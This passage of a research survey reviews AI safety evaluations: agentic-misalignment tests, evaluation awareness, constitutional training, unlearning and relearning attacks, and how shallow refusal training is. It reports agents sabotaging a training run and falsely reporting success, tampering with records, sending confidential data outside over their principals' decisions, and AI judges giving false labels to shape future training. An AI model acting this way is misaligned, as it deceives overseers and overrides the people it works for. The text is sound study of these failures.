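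Anthropic's models also did better overall on OpenAI's specification than OpenAI's own models. The two companies want many of the same things from a chatbot, so a high score on a specification is weak evidence that a model learned from it. Results on the statements where the companies differ are more informative. OpenAI's specification called for refusals of about one sentence, with no preaching. GPT-4.1 complied, while Claude's refusals were often long and sometimes judgmental. This difference suggests that OpenAI's training did instil at least one of the company's particular preferences. The 2022 experiments lacked this kind of discriminant evidence.

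### Searching for new failures

By 2026, Anthropic had greatly reduced blackmail in the original scenarios. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that nobody had trained against. The team included researchers from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, so it was only partly independent. They wrote simulated jobs for AI agents, had another AI play the people and the computer systems, and read the transcripts. When they found a serious failure, they ran that scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models.

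In the first scenario, an agent works on a fictional project to remove part of a model's ability to report on itself. The agent has objected on welfare grounds, and the project lead has overruled it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced the data for the procedure with zeros, so the run would appear to succeed but change nothing, and then posted a summary reporting success. It admitted what it had done only when the lead asked direct questions. In the second scenario, a founder who is closing his company asks the agent to tidy up files that record a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. In the third, an agent at an AI company discovers that the company is about to publish a misleading safety result. Claude Opus 4.5 raised this internally, tried to email outside auditors and, when the system blocked the email, gave a hesitant employee the evidence and drafted a post for her to publish.

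In the fourth experiment, AI judges each read a transcript in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and had to label whether Claude had complied. The correct label was always "no", but the researchers told the judges that developers would use transcripts with that label to train future models not to refuse.

| Model | Changed the training run without permission (of 20) | Tampered with company records (of 20) | Sent confidential information outside (of 20) | Gave the false label (of 90 calls) |
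|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 62.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 74.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 | 6 | 1 | 1.1% |

Gemini hid 11 of its 19 changes to the training run. The Claude models and GPT-5.5 always told the team about their changes, but they still overrode a decision that was not theirs to make. Anthropic's constitution covers this case fairly directly. When Claude thinks it should depart from its instructions, it should "err on the side of the most cautious action available", such as objecting or declining to continue.

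The false labels were not simple mistakes, because Opus 4.8's rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3% when the researchers reversed the stated consequence so that the correct label would protect refusals. A stricter definition of compliance reduced the problem considerably. Giving the judges an explicit option to decline also helped, but Opus 4.8 still gave the false label 16.7% of the time when it had that option under the original definition. This matters for constitutional training in particular because an AI judge supplies much of the training signal. If the judge has preferences about what future models are like, the signal may reflect those preferences as well as what the developer wrote.

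In several of these cases, Claude acted on a moral objection and broke a rule about how to object. Training that emphasizes ethical reasoning could plausibly make a model less willing to blackmail people but more willing to override them when it disagrees. Lynch and colleagues did not test this, which would require comparing versions of the same model with and without that training.

The researchers warn against reading the table as a ranking. They were searching for failures, and they adjusted each scenario until it produced them in particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first scenario. They chose the transcripts for the labelling experiment because the topics were ones Claude models tend to treat as important. A low failure rate may only mean that nobody found a version of the scenario in which that model fails. The samples are also small. By the formula used earlier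 for Navaie's survey, zero failures in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

The results refute the idea that eliminating blackmail in the original scenarios had eliminated the underlying tendency to act against the people in charge. A search aimed at failures can refute such a claim with one clear counterexample. The results can't show how often agents misbehave in real use, or whether constitutional training made them better or worse than they would otherwise have been.

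### Models that recognize the test

Held-out tests depend on the model treating the situation as real. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, ran into this problem when they trained models not to scheme. They used deliberative alignment, a method similar to constitutional training, to teach the models to read and reason about a general written specification against scheming before acting. They then measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or underperforming on purpose, in a diverse set of tests. According to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), the rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in the company's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

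A thirtyfold reduction is impressive, but OpenAI reported that rare, serious failures remained. It also cautioned that the models might have become better at recognizing tests, which would lower the measured rate even if their behaviour elsewhere stayed the same. A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model never acts covertly when it suspects a test. Then:

measured rate = rate when it suspects nothing × (1 − share of runs in which it suspects a test)

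If the training had changed only how often o3 suspected a test, o3 would have had to suspect one in at least 97% of runs to bring the rate down from 13% to 0.4%. Evaluation awareness therefore probably doesn't account for the whole improvement, but it could easily distort the estimate of the remaining rate. If the training really lowered the rate to 1%, suspicion in 60% of runs would be enough to produce the reported 0.4%.

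Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on artificial honeypots, provides direct evidence of such a distortion. Lynch and colleagues mention that when researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%. Changing a model's activations may have other effects too, so the 7% is not a reliable estimate of how it would behave outside a test, but the increase is a reason to doubt that the original 0% reflects that behavior.

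A model can say that it suspects an evaluation and still misbehave. In the scenario about the training run, Gemini 3.1 Pro remarked in 12 of 20 runs that it might be in an evaluation. It then committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs, compared with 4 of the other 8. These samples are too small to show whether sabotage was more or less likely when the model voiced suspicion.

The problem also doesn't seem to come only from safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In related work on o3 and newer models, OpenAI found that reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen increased during capabilities training. The increase appeared in games and capability tests as well as in alignment tests.

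Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being evaluated by looking for mentions of it in what the model writes, so a drop in the measured rate is ambiguous. Forkast reported in 2026 that Apollo Research found OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment evaluation in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have suspected a test less often or only mentioned its suspicions less often. These two explanations have nearly opposite implications for interpreting a low rate of misbehaviour.

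### Attempts by other groups

The closest outside counterpart to Anthropic's experiments had a mostly disappointing result. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution of five rules, using synthetic documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with an AI judge. (Roger works at Anthropic, so the study is not wholly external.) Two of the rules were arbitrary preferences that the original model lacked, one for certain cheeses and one for America. After training, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, so it had clearly learned its constitution.

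Training on a constitution did not make the model behave better in the agentic scenarios. The researchers trained three versions, each on a constitution with the same rules but different reasons for following them. Two versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. The training reduced cheating on short written tasks but not on a set of difficult coding tasks. When later training rewarded breaking the rules, the models learned to break them.

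The choice of reasons made little difference either. This does not necessarily contradict *Teaching Claude Why*, because the only constitution that grounded its rules in a value derived them all from America's interests, even the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The ethical reasoning in Anthropic's advice dataset is very different. The model was also small, and the constitution was far shorter and odder than Claude's. The experiment shows that learning a constitution is not enough to improve an agent's behaviour, but it leaves open whether a better constitution and richer data would be enough.

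In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) also tested whether documents about well-behaved AIs improve a model's conduct. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, and about 1% of the training text was synthetic documents in which AIs do the right thing in high-stakes situations. On questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, the share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. The documents covered scenarios from those questions, but the share also fell, from 40% to 6%, on a second set of questions for which the researchers had generated no documents.

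This is strong evidence that the documents change which answer a model picks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested whether the effect extends to agents. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents, trained another on documents about misbehaving AIs, and gave a third neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training, but no safety training, which might have obscured the effect. The models scored in the expected order on the multiple-choice questions, but their average scores on the agentic tests did not differ significantly.

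In chat, both sets of documents produced scores at least as good as training without them, and on one benchmark the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about good AIs. OpenAI's researchers suggest that either set may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good behaviour later. If so, the documents can help without working as their designers intended. The researchers stress that they tried only one kind of document and might have needed more of it, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's success with documents about a specific constitution.

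The timing of the documents may also matter. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short first-person reflections based on a constitution into about 10% of the documents used to train a model of 3 billion parameters. When the reflections appeared from the start of training, the model followed the constitution better and made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas that differed from its training. A model that saw them only near the end became harder to jailbreak but did no better on the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues, however, got most of the benefit from documents added in the last 10% of training, and Anthropic added its documents after the base model's main training. The three groups used different models, texts and tests, any of which might explain the disagreement. Minder and colleagues also tested their models by having them choose between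 two written options, a kind of test that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young consider a poor guide to how agents behave.

Constitutional training is also supposed to extend to rules that nobody has demonstrated, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* tested this with the trading charter. The training documents covered all seven of its rules, but the worked assignments illustrated only five. The models followed those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air's compliance rose from 19% without the documents to 53% with them, while a smaller model's rose only from 26% to 37%. These gains still depended partly on demonstrations, because the documents included worked examples of AIs applying the two rules. When the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions of AIs following the rules, the gains shrank in both models.

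The broadest positive result comes from OpenAI, which trained a model through direct practice instead of documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training on traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into a model's usual reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of deception and harmful behaviour by agents, than one given the same amount of training without this material. Training only on health conversations improved behaviour in other fields, and training that left out health and science still improved answers on health, as judged by physician-written rubrics.

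Leaving a whole field out of training is a good way to make a test independent, and the comparison model rules out the explanation that any extra training would have helped. But the 53 benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they provide fewer than 53 separate confirmations, and OpenAI both developed the method and ran the comparison. Its researchers trained on a list of traits, not a full specification, so the result is better evidence that good behaviour can spread beyond its training examples than that any particular constitution works.

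## Trying to recover knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove

RMU brought Zephyr-7B's score on hazardous biology questions close to chance. That would happen whether RMU had erased the knowledge or only stopped the model from using it, so more questions of the same kind wouldn't show which had happened.

A relearning test can tell erasure from suppression. Researchers briefly train the unlearned model on something that could not teach it the missing answers, then repeat the questions. If the knowledge is gone, accuracy should stay low. If accuracy jumps, the model must have had the knowledge all along, since the new training did not supply it. The size of the jump is easiest to judge as recovery, the share of the lost accuracy that returns:

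recovery = (accuracy after further training − accuracy after unlearning) / (original accuracy − accuracy after unlearning)

Suppose a model answers 64% of the questions correctly before unlearning and 27% afterwards. Researchers then train it briefly on unrelated text, and it answers 60% correctly. It has regained 33 of the 37 points it lost, or about 89%, so most of the knowledge was only suppressed. If accuracy had risen to just 30%, the model would have regained about 8% of the loss, and erasure would be a much better explanation.

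Retraining on the forgotten material itself will eventually teach it to any model, so the result means little without comparison to a model that never knew it. Some of the later studies use this method anyway because it is closer to what a determined attacker would do. Whatever the training text, high recovery shows that the knowledge was still there, while low recovery may only mean that nobody tried the right kind of training.

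### Facts that bring back other facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested unlearning on facts that cannot be inferred from one another. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 does not help in dating the release of Pac-Man. They made Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) unlearn a set of such facts, retrained it on four fifths of the set (628 questions), and tested it on the remaining fifth (157).

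The researchers tested three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which trains the model to do badly on the unwanted text and well on ordinary text. The facts to be unlearned came from historical dates, academic exam questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The researchers used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for testing, so a method could not pass just by making the model worse at one format.

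For every method and all three sources, retraining brought accuracy on the untouched fifth back to at least 88% of the original model's. These results are for unlearned models that had lost no more than 5% of their accuracy on other material. The 88% is a ratio of two accuracies, which makes unlearning look somewhat worse than the recovery measure defined above. In the invented example, a model that returned to 56% would score 88% on Deeb and Roger's measure but 78% on recovery, and a model that regained nothing would still score 42% on Deeb and Roger's. By either measure, most of the knowledge had survived. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on ordinary material fell to 25%, retraining still brought back most of the dates.

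Deeb and Roger found one exception when they taught the model random birth years for made-up people and then had it unlearn them. After the same retraining, the birth years came back in the model unlearned with RMU, but mostly did not with the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% after this retraining, which confirmed that the facts revealed little about each other. Deeb and Roger suspect that facts taught in a short extra round of training are easier to remove than those learned in a model's main training. If so, a method that removes newly taught facts may still fail to remove the knowledge people worry about.

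(An early version of the paper reported the opposite result for birthdays. Some names appeared twice with different dates, which the researchers noticed only after a reviewer asked about duplicates.)

Deeb and Roger accept that their test can miss hidden knowledge. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. To check, they built a model that hid selected birthdays while still answering questions about similar ones. Its accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%, recovering 76% of the lost accuracy. This is reassuring, but knowledge that researchers hide on purpose may be easier to recover than knowledge that becomes hidden in other ways.

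### Ten ordinary examples

In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested whether unlearning was any harder to reverse than refusal training. They compared the published RMU version of Zephyr-7B with two versions they trained themselves. One used negative preference optimization (NPO), an unlearning method that treats hazardous answers as examples of what not to write. The other used direct preference optimization (DPO), a standard form of preference training, to teach the model to refuse hazardous questions. They then trained each model on ten ordinary examples from a set that excluded the hazardous topics.

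| Method | Biology score before | After unlearning or refusal training | After ten ordinary examples | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 64.4% | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 64.4% | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 64.4% | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

Refusal training isn't expected to delete knowledge, so its 80% result is unsurprising. RMU was designed to remove knowledge, yet it was easier to reverse than refusal training. With 1,000 ordinary examples, all three models recovered fully. NPO was the hardest to reverse with ten examples, but it had also lowered the model's MMLU score by six points, compared with one point for RMU.

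Another result is even harder to reconcile with erasure. Łucki and colleagues adjusted the RMU model's activations as it answered, without changing any weights, and its score rose to 64.7%, slightly above its score before unlearning.

These findings change how two checks in the original RMU evaluation should be interpreted. In the first, a probe failed to find the answers in the unlearned model's activations. Łucki and colleagues got a similar result when they tried to read answers from the activations layer by layer, with a best score of 31.8%. The check was accurate, but it could only detect knowledge that reached the activations, and the weights still held the rest. In the second, an automated search for prompts produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps, because the search was poorly matched to the defence. When Łucki and colleagues adapted it to the way RMU works, it found prompts that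 raised the score from 29.9% to 53.9%.

A model can regain its quiz score without becoming able to give usable help. With some of the successful prompts, the model picked the right options but still could not hold a conversation, and with others it talked fluently but was often wrong. Shortcuts can also raise quiz scores. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. Some of the returning accuracy may therefore be test-taking skill that unlearning had disrupted. Such skill can't explain a score of 61.6%, but it might explain a good part of NPO's 52.7%.

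### Recoverable or destructive

In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (September 2025), Zhang, Qian and colleagues examined six unlearning methods on three models, using news articles, the Harry Potter books and WMDP. They concluded that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model.

To see what unlearning changes, the researchers deleted words from each question one at a time and measured how much the model's answer depended on each word. On questions about the news, a model relied on the same key words as before unlearning in 70% of cases where it could still answer, but in 35% of cases where it seemed to have lost the answer. Unlearning had apparently weakened the link between the question's important words and the answer. Rewording the prompts, without retraining, recovered on average 51% of the lost answers about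 the news and 31% of those about the books. A few of these may be lucky guesses, because the researchers tried several wordings per question.

According to Zhang and colleagues, many unlearning methods penalize every word in the unwanted text, including common words that the model needs for everything else. Applying these methods more strongly therefore damages the model's general ability.

Even the original drop in quiz scores doesn't carry over reliably to other models. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) tested RMU and two variants, one of them their own, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They multiplied a score for forgetting by a score for retained general knowledge. On Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, RMU scored no better than the unmodified model. It clearly helped only on Mistral, the model from which Zephyr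 was derived. Two of the twelve combinations of method and model scored zero, which their formula gives when general knowledge falls to chance.

### Methods built to survive relearning

The dilemma is a generalization about existing methods, and some researchers think they can escape it by being more selective about what they change. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025) allow a change to a weight only if it would not hurt the model's performance on ordinary text. They calculate the changes from a copy of the model that they keep training to regain the unwanted knowledge, because they expect suppressed knowledge to be hard to erase until it is active again.

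After relearning, MUDMAN did 40% better than TAR, an earlier method designed to resist tampering, although Sondej and colleagues left out TAR's first step to simplify the comparison. The models were small, with between 14 million and 1 billion parameters. The team ran many trials of each method and kept the settings that did best on the relearning test. Because they did this for both methods, the comparison is reasonably fair, but the settings may not suit other kinds of attack. They say it would take a test like Deeb and Roger's to settle whether MUDMAN removes knowledge or only makes it harder to recover.

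*RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) introduces a later method and offers a possible reason why unlearning fails. It examines which directions in Llama 3.1's activations vary most when the model reads hazardous biology. The top 50 were largely shared with harmless text and corresponded to words like "virus" and "the". Earlier unlearning methods put 33 to 41% of the measured change to the model's weights into these directions, and a retraining attack put 34% there. If both change the same shared parts of the model, that would explain why unlearning does collateral damage and why retraining undoes it. RepSelect damps these directions before each update, which reduces their share to about 6%.

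The team tested RepSelect on five datasets and three models, retraining each model on examples that did not overlap with the test. They measured how far the probability of the unwanted answers stayed below its original level after retraining. With RepSelect, this remaining drop was 4 to 40 times as large as with the best rival, and MMLU scores stayed within 1 to 2% of the original model's. The team also tried an attack designed with knowledge of the method, a more demanding check than MUDMAN faced, and it did no better than ordinary retraining.

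The multiples make RepSelect's advantage look more decisive than it is. In an invented example, if a rival lowers the probability of an answer from 0.50 to 0.49 and RepSelect lowers it to 0.40, RepSelect's drop is ten times as large, but the model still has four fifths of the original probability. The rivals also started from a weak position, because the team stopped every method once it had disturbed ordinary text by a small fixed amount, and on hazardous biology with Llama 3.1, only RepSelect achieved much forgetting within that limit. Sondej and colleagues again tuned the methods against the relearning attack. Sondej and Yang worked on both MUDMAN and RepSelect, so a test by an unconnected group would add a good deal of evidence.

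### Fewer answers, same knowledge

Whether unlearning counts as successful depends heavily on what researchers count as forgetting. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) is an example. It presents a method intended to remove offensive hacking skills without harming legitimate security work. The method records a model's activations on harmless questions that resemble hazardous ones and finds the main directions in which those activations vary. It then trains the model to do badly on hazardous text, using only changes that have no effect along those directions.

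Qwen3.5-4B complied with 17.9% of hazardous requests before the training and 1.5% after. Yet its accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice cybersecurity questions barely changed, from 49.3% to 48.0%. If the model guesses at random on questions it can't answer, these scores mean it could answer about 32% of them before the training and 31% after. If the training had erased the facts, the model should also have lost the ability to pick them out of a list. Instead, the training made the model less likely to answer open requests, as refusal training does.

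Results for all four models support this reading. The compliance figures in the table come from a separate test with a slightly different starting rate for Qwen.

| Model | Complied with hazardous requests | Cybersecurity questions correct | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
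| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

SmolLM3 is the most informative case. It almost never refused anything before the training, and the training had no effect on its compliance. Ronchetti suggests that the method makes technical answers less likely, so a model that has already learned to refuse some requests refuses more of them. That would explain why SmolLM3 didn't change, whereas erasing the facts would not depend on whether a model had learned to refuse. Granite did lose much of its score on the hazardous questions, but it also lost 20 points on MMLU, which is the destructive outcome that Zhang and colleagues described.

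Ronchetti also promises "durable resistance against adversarial relearning" in the paper's abstract. Qwen's score did not rise during 100 steps of retraining, but unlearning had lowered it by only 1.2 points, or about 24 of the 1,987 questions, so there was little to recover. Measured recovery is unreliable when the loss is this small. A comparison model without the method's constraint lost 2.1 points and then regained 2.6, a recovery of 121%. Ronchetti acknowledges the narrow margin and says plainly that the method mainly steers models toward refusing, but the title and abstract give a different impression.

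### Leaving the material out of training

All these methods try to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. O'Brien and colleagues instead tried to keep the model from learning it. They trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and for some of the models they first filtered out documents about dangerous biology. Their stricter filter dropped any document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version used a small classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the keyword list had flagged. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

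Because WMDP has shortcuts, the team made two harder versions of its biology test. One left out every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other did not show the options together, so the model could not compare them. On the second version, the filtered models scored at chance, with no general loss on unrelated subjects.

The filtered models also passed both kinds of relearning test. Training on Wikipedia articles did not improve their scores on hazardous biology, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text much as RMU does. When the team trained the filtered models directly on biology papers related to the hazardous topics, they resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the other defences withstood. Earlier methods had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

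This is the best result for removal so far, but the test was not fully independent of the filter. The filter's keywords came from WMDP's collection of biology papers, which also supplied the material for the retraining attack and many of the test questions. A filter built from one collection may miss dangerous material that uses other vocabulary. The models were also weak for their size, and nobody knows whether a much more capable model could work out the missing facts from the biology left in its training data.

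O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps a lot, because anyone able to run a hundred could run thousands more. They think a shortage of good training material is more likely to stop an attacker, and note that creating WMDP's data and tests cost more than $200,000. They also suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts found in relatively few documents but not for general tendencies. They tested another group's models, which were trained on data without toxic text, and found that filtering did not consistently make the models harder to corrupt.

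One of their failures began with the sensible idea that if leaving out true information helps, adding false information should help more. They had Claude rewrite the biology papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. The team suspects that the papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit shortcuts in the questions.

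### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before training, so it doesn't help a developer whose model is already trained. Distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, lets the developer train a new model without sorting through all the original data.

The case for trying to recover unlearned knowledge rests on an experiment in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only one until their outputs were almost identical, on Korean text as well as English. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had unlearned Korean. But when the researchers trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to imitate the same outputs,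 learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Two models can therefore behave alike while only one of them retains the knowledge.

The researchers then replaced the English-only teacher with models that had gone through ordinary unlearning. New models trained to copy these teachers learned the abilities visible in the teachers' outputs, but not most of the suppressed ones. The suppressed abilities were much harder to restore with 500 steps of retraining, and in some cases the copies were almost as resistant as models trained on filtered data. The method worked best when unlearning had suppressed only the intended abilities. On arithmetic, RMU had damaged addition and subtraction while suppressing multiplication and division, and the copy of that model gave weaker results.

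Training a fresh model is expensive, so the team also tried damaging the unlearned model and then repairing it by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Here α controls how much of the old model to discard, and β sets the strength of the noise. When both are 1, nothing of the old model remains. Larger values of α made relearning harder, but the model then took more computing power to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance to relearning of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60 to 80% of the computing power and needing labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

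Those figures come from small models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. On Gemma-2-2B and WMDP, the method still slowed relearning across seven kinds of attack, but it lowered MMLU by an average of 4.88 points, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little repair training, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training. That is plausible, but confirming it would take a much larger run. The 500 steps are also far fewer than the 10,000 that filtering withstood, though the models and attacks differ too much to compare directly.

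### Information supplied in the prompt

A model without dangerous knowledge can still use that knowledge if it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions that a non-expert could answer only with the relevant paper's abstract. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. A distilled model would presumably do the same, since distillation is meant to preserve general ability. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked when the team both retrained the model and supplied the text.

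How much this matters depends on the user. Someone who has already found the right paper may gain little from having a model read it to them, but a model that searches the web by itself could find papers that the user would not. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its model's weights private might benefit, because it could train the model without the dangerous material and give only trusted researchers access to a database that contains it.

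## Testing refusal training against determined misuse

Refusal training, unlike unlearning, leaves the knowledge in the model, so a refusal doesn't show that the model has forgotten anything. A high refusal rate on plainly harmful requests shows that the model learned to refuse them, which is enough to stop someone who asks once and gives up.

Many models pass this test, so it does little to separate the safe ones from the unsafe ones. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, trained small models on text about an invented world of drugs and their effects, in which the only harmful requests asked how to injure someone. They prepared the text differently for each model, then taught all of them to refuse. Every model turned down direct harmful requests. Under attack, however, a model whose text had been stripped of all harmful effects almost never complied, while one trained on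 text that presented harmful uses as dangerous complied 43% of the time. After further training on harmless data, the second model's figure rose to 62%. (The first model was safe at a price, since removing so much text cut accuracy on harmless questions from 73% to 54%.)

A claim that a model resists misuse has to hold against people who keep trying. Checking it requires an adaptive test, in which testers know how the safeguard works and adjust their attacks to it. Many published defences have failed once testers adapted to them, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes this as typical.

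An average refusal rate is a poor measure of resistance to determined misuse, because an attacker needs only one success. If a model refuses 99% of harmful attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most requests in a field, is worse because whoever finds one can reuse it. A more useful measure is how much effort a skilled tester needs to find a universal jailbreak.

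OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) illustrates the difference between a fixed attack and an adaptive one. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. With the best one, an attacker could complete 10% of a set of hacking tasks, which fell to 0% after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, kept looking for new attacks. It found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round, often within hours, and expected further testing to find more like them. The 0% result applies to an attack OpenAI already knew about and is almost no guide to the next one. The institute had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback from the classifiers, so outsiders would probably need longer.

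### The first words of a reply

Refusals may give way partly because of what the training changes. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that it mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. The chance that a model writes a particular harmful reply is a product:

chance of the whole reply = chance of its first token × chance of the rest, given the first token

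Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the first factor. The refusal rate would then look excellent, but the model would be as likely as before to continue a harmful reply once it had started one.

Qi and colleagues tested the chat versions of Llama 2 and Gemma, each with 7 billion parameters, on 330 harmful instructions. Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then started each reply from the base models, which had no refusal training, with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful replies fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma. Adding these words reduced harmful replies nearly as much as refusal training did, presumably because a reply that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to comply.

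They also found that the chat and base models' probabilities for each token of a harmful reply differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. The usual training would explain this. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, since nobody naturally answers half of a dangerous question and then declines. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely begins a harmful reply, so it gets almost no practice at stopping partway through one.

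To give Llama the practice it had lacked, the researchers trained it further on 256 examples. About half the time, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of harmful text before switching to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful, and its win rate against a reference model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. The success rate of the attack most like the new examples fell from 42–57%, depending on the variant, to 3–5%. This was the largest gain but came from the least independent test, because the attack shares its format with the training examples. Against two other known attacks, success on the main question set fell from 36.5% to 18.4% and from 54.9% to 11.3%. These are worthwhile improvements, but all three attacks existed before the remedy, so the results don't show how it would fare against testers who had studied it. The model also remained vulnerable to anyone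 who could retrain it on harmful data.

A further experiment gives better evidence that refusals depend mostly on the first few tokens. If they do, protecting only those tokens during retraining should preserve the refusals. Ordinary retraining on harmful data raised Llama's rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 88.9%. When Qi and colleagues added a strong penalty for changing the first five tokens and a weak one for the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6%. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could use this method, but it doesn't protect a model that people can download and retrain as they like.

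### How well established the shallow account is

Reviewers in 2026 were fairly cautious about such explanations, including the idea that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing its internal representations. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), who surveyed 373 studies of evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat this idea as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation. Li, Tang and colleagues write only that safety training confined to the later stages "may remain shallow and fragile".

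Newer measurements suggest that depth varies with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged form of training with standard DPO, the preference method mentioned earlier, on three models. The researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed unsafe text at each position in a reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 for the staged method and 3.3 for standard DPO. The staged method reached much deeper, but standard DPO still had some effect well past the opening words.

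The account may also describe a model's behaviour better than its internal states. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations differ more clearly between harmful and harmless replies as the reply gets longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. The activations may therefore still show that a reply is harmful long after the point at which the model's training makes it likely to stop.

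Qi and colleagues make a good case for the two model families they tested, particularly because they changed the supposed cause and saw the expected effect. It is less clear how well their account describes current models, whose developers know about the problem and can train against it. Researchers have to test that separately for each model, just as they have to test whether faults planted in a model survive safety training.

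### Jailbreaks that produce useless answers

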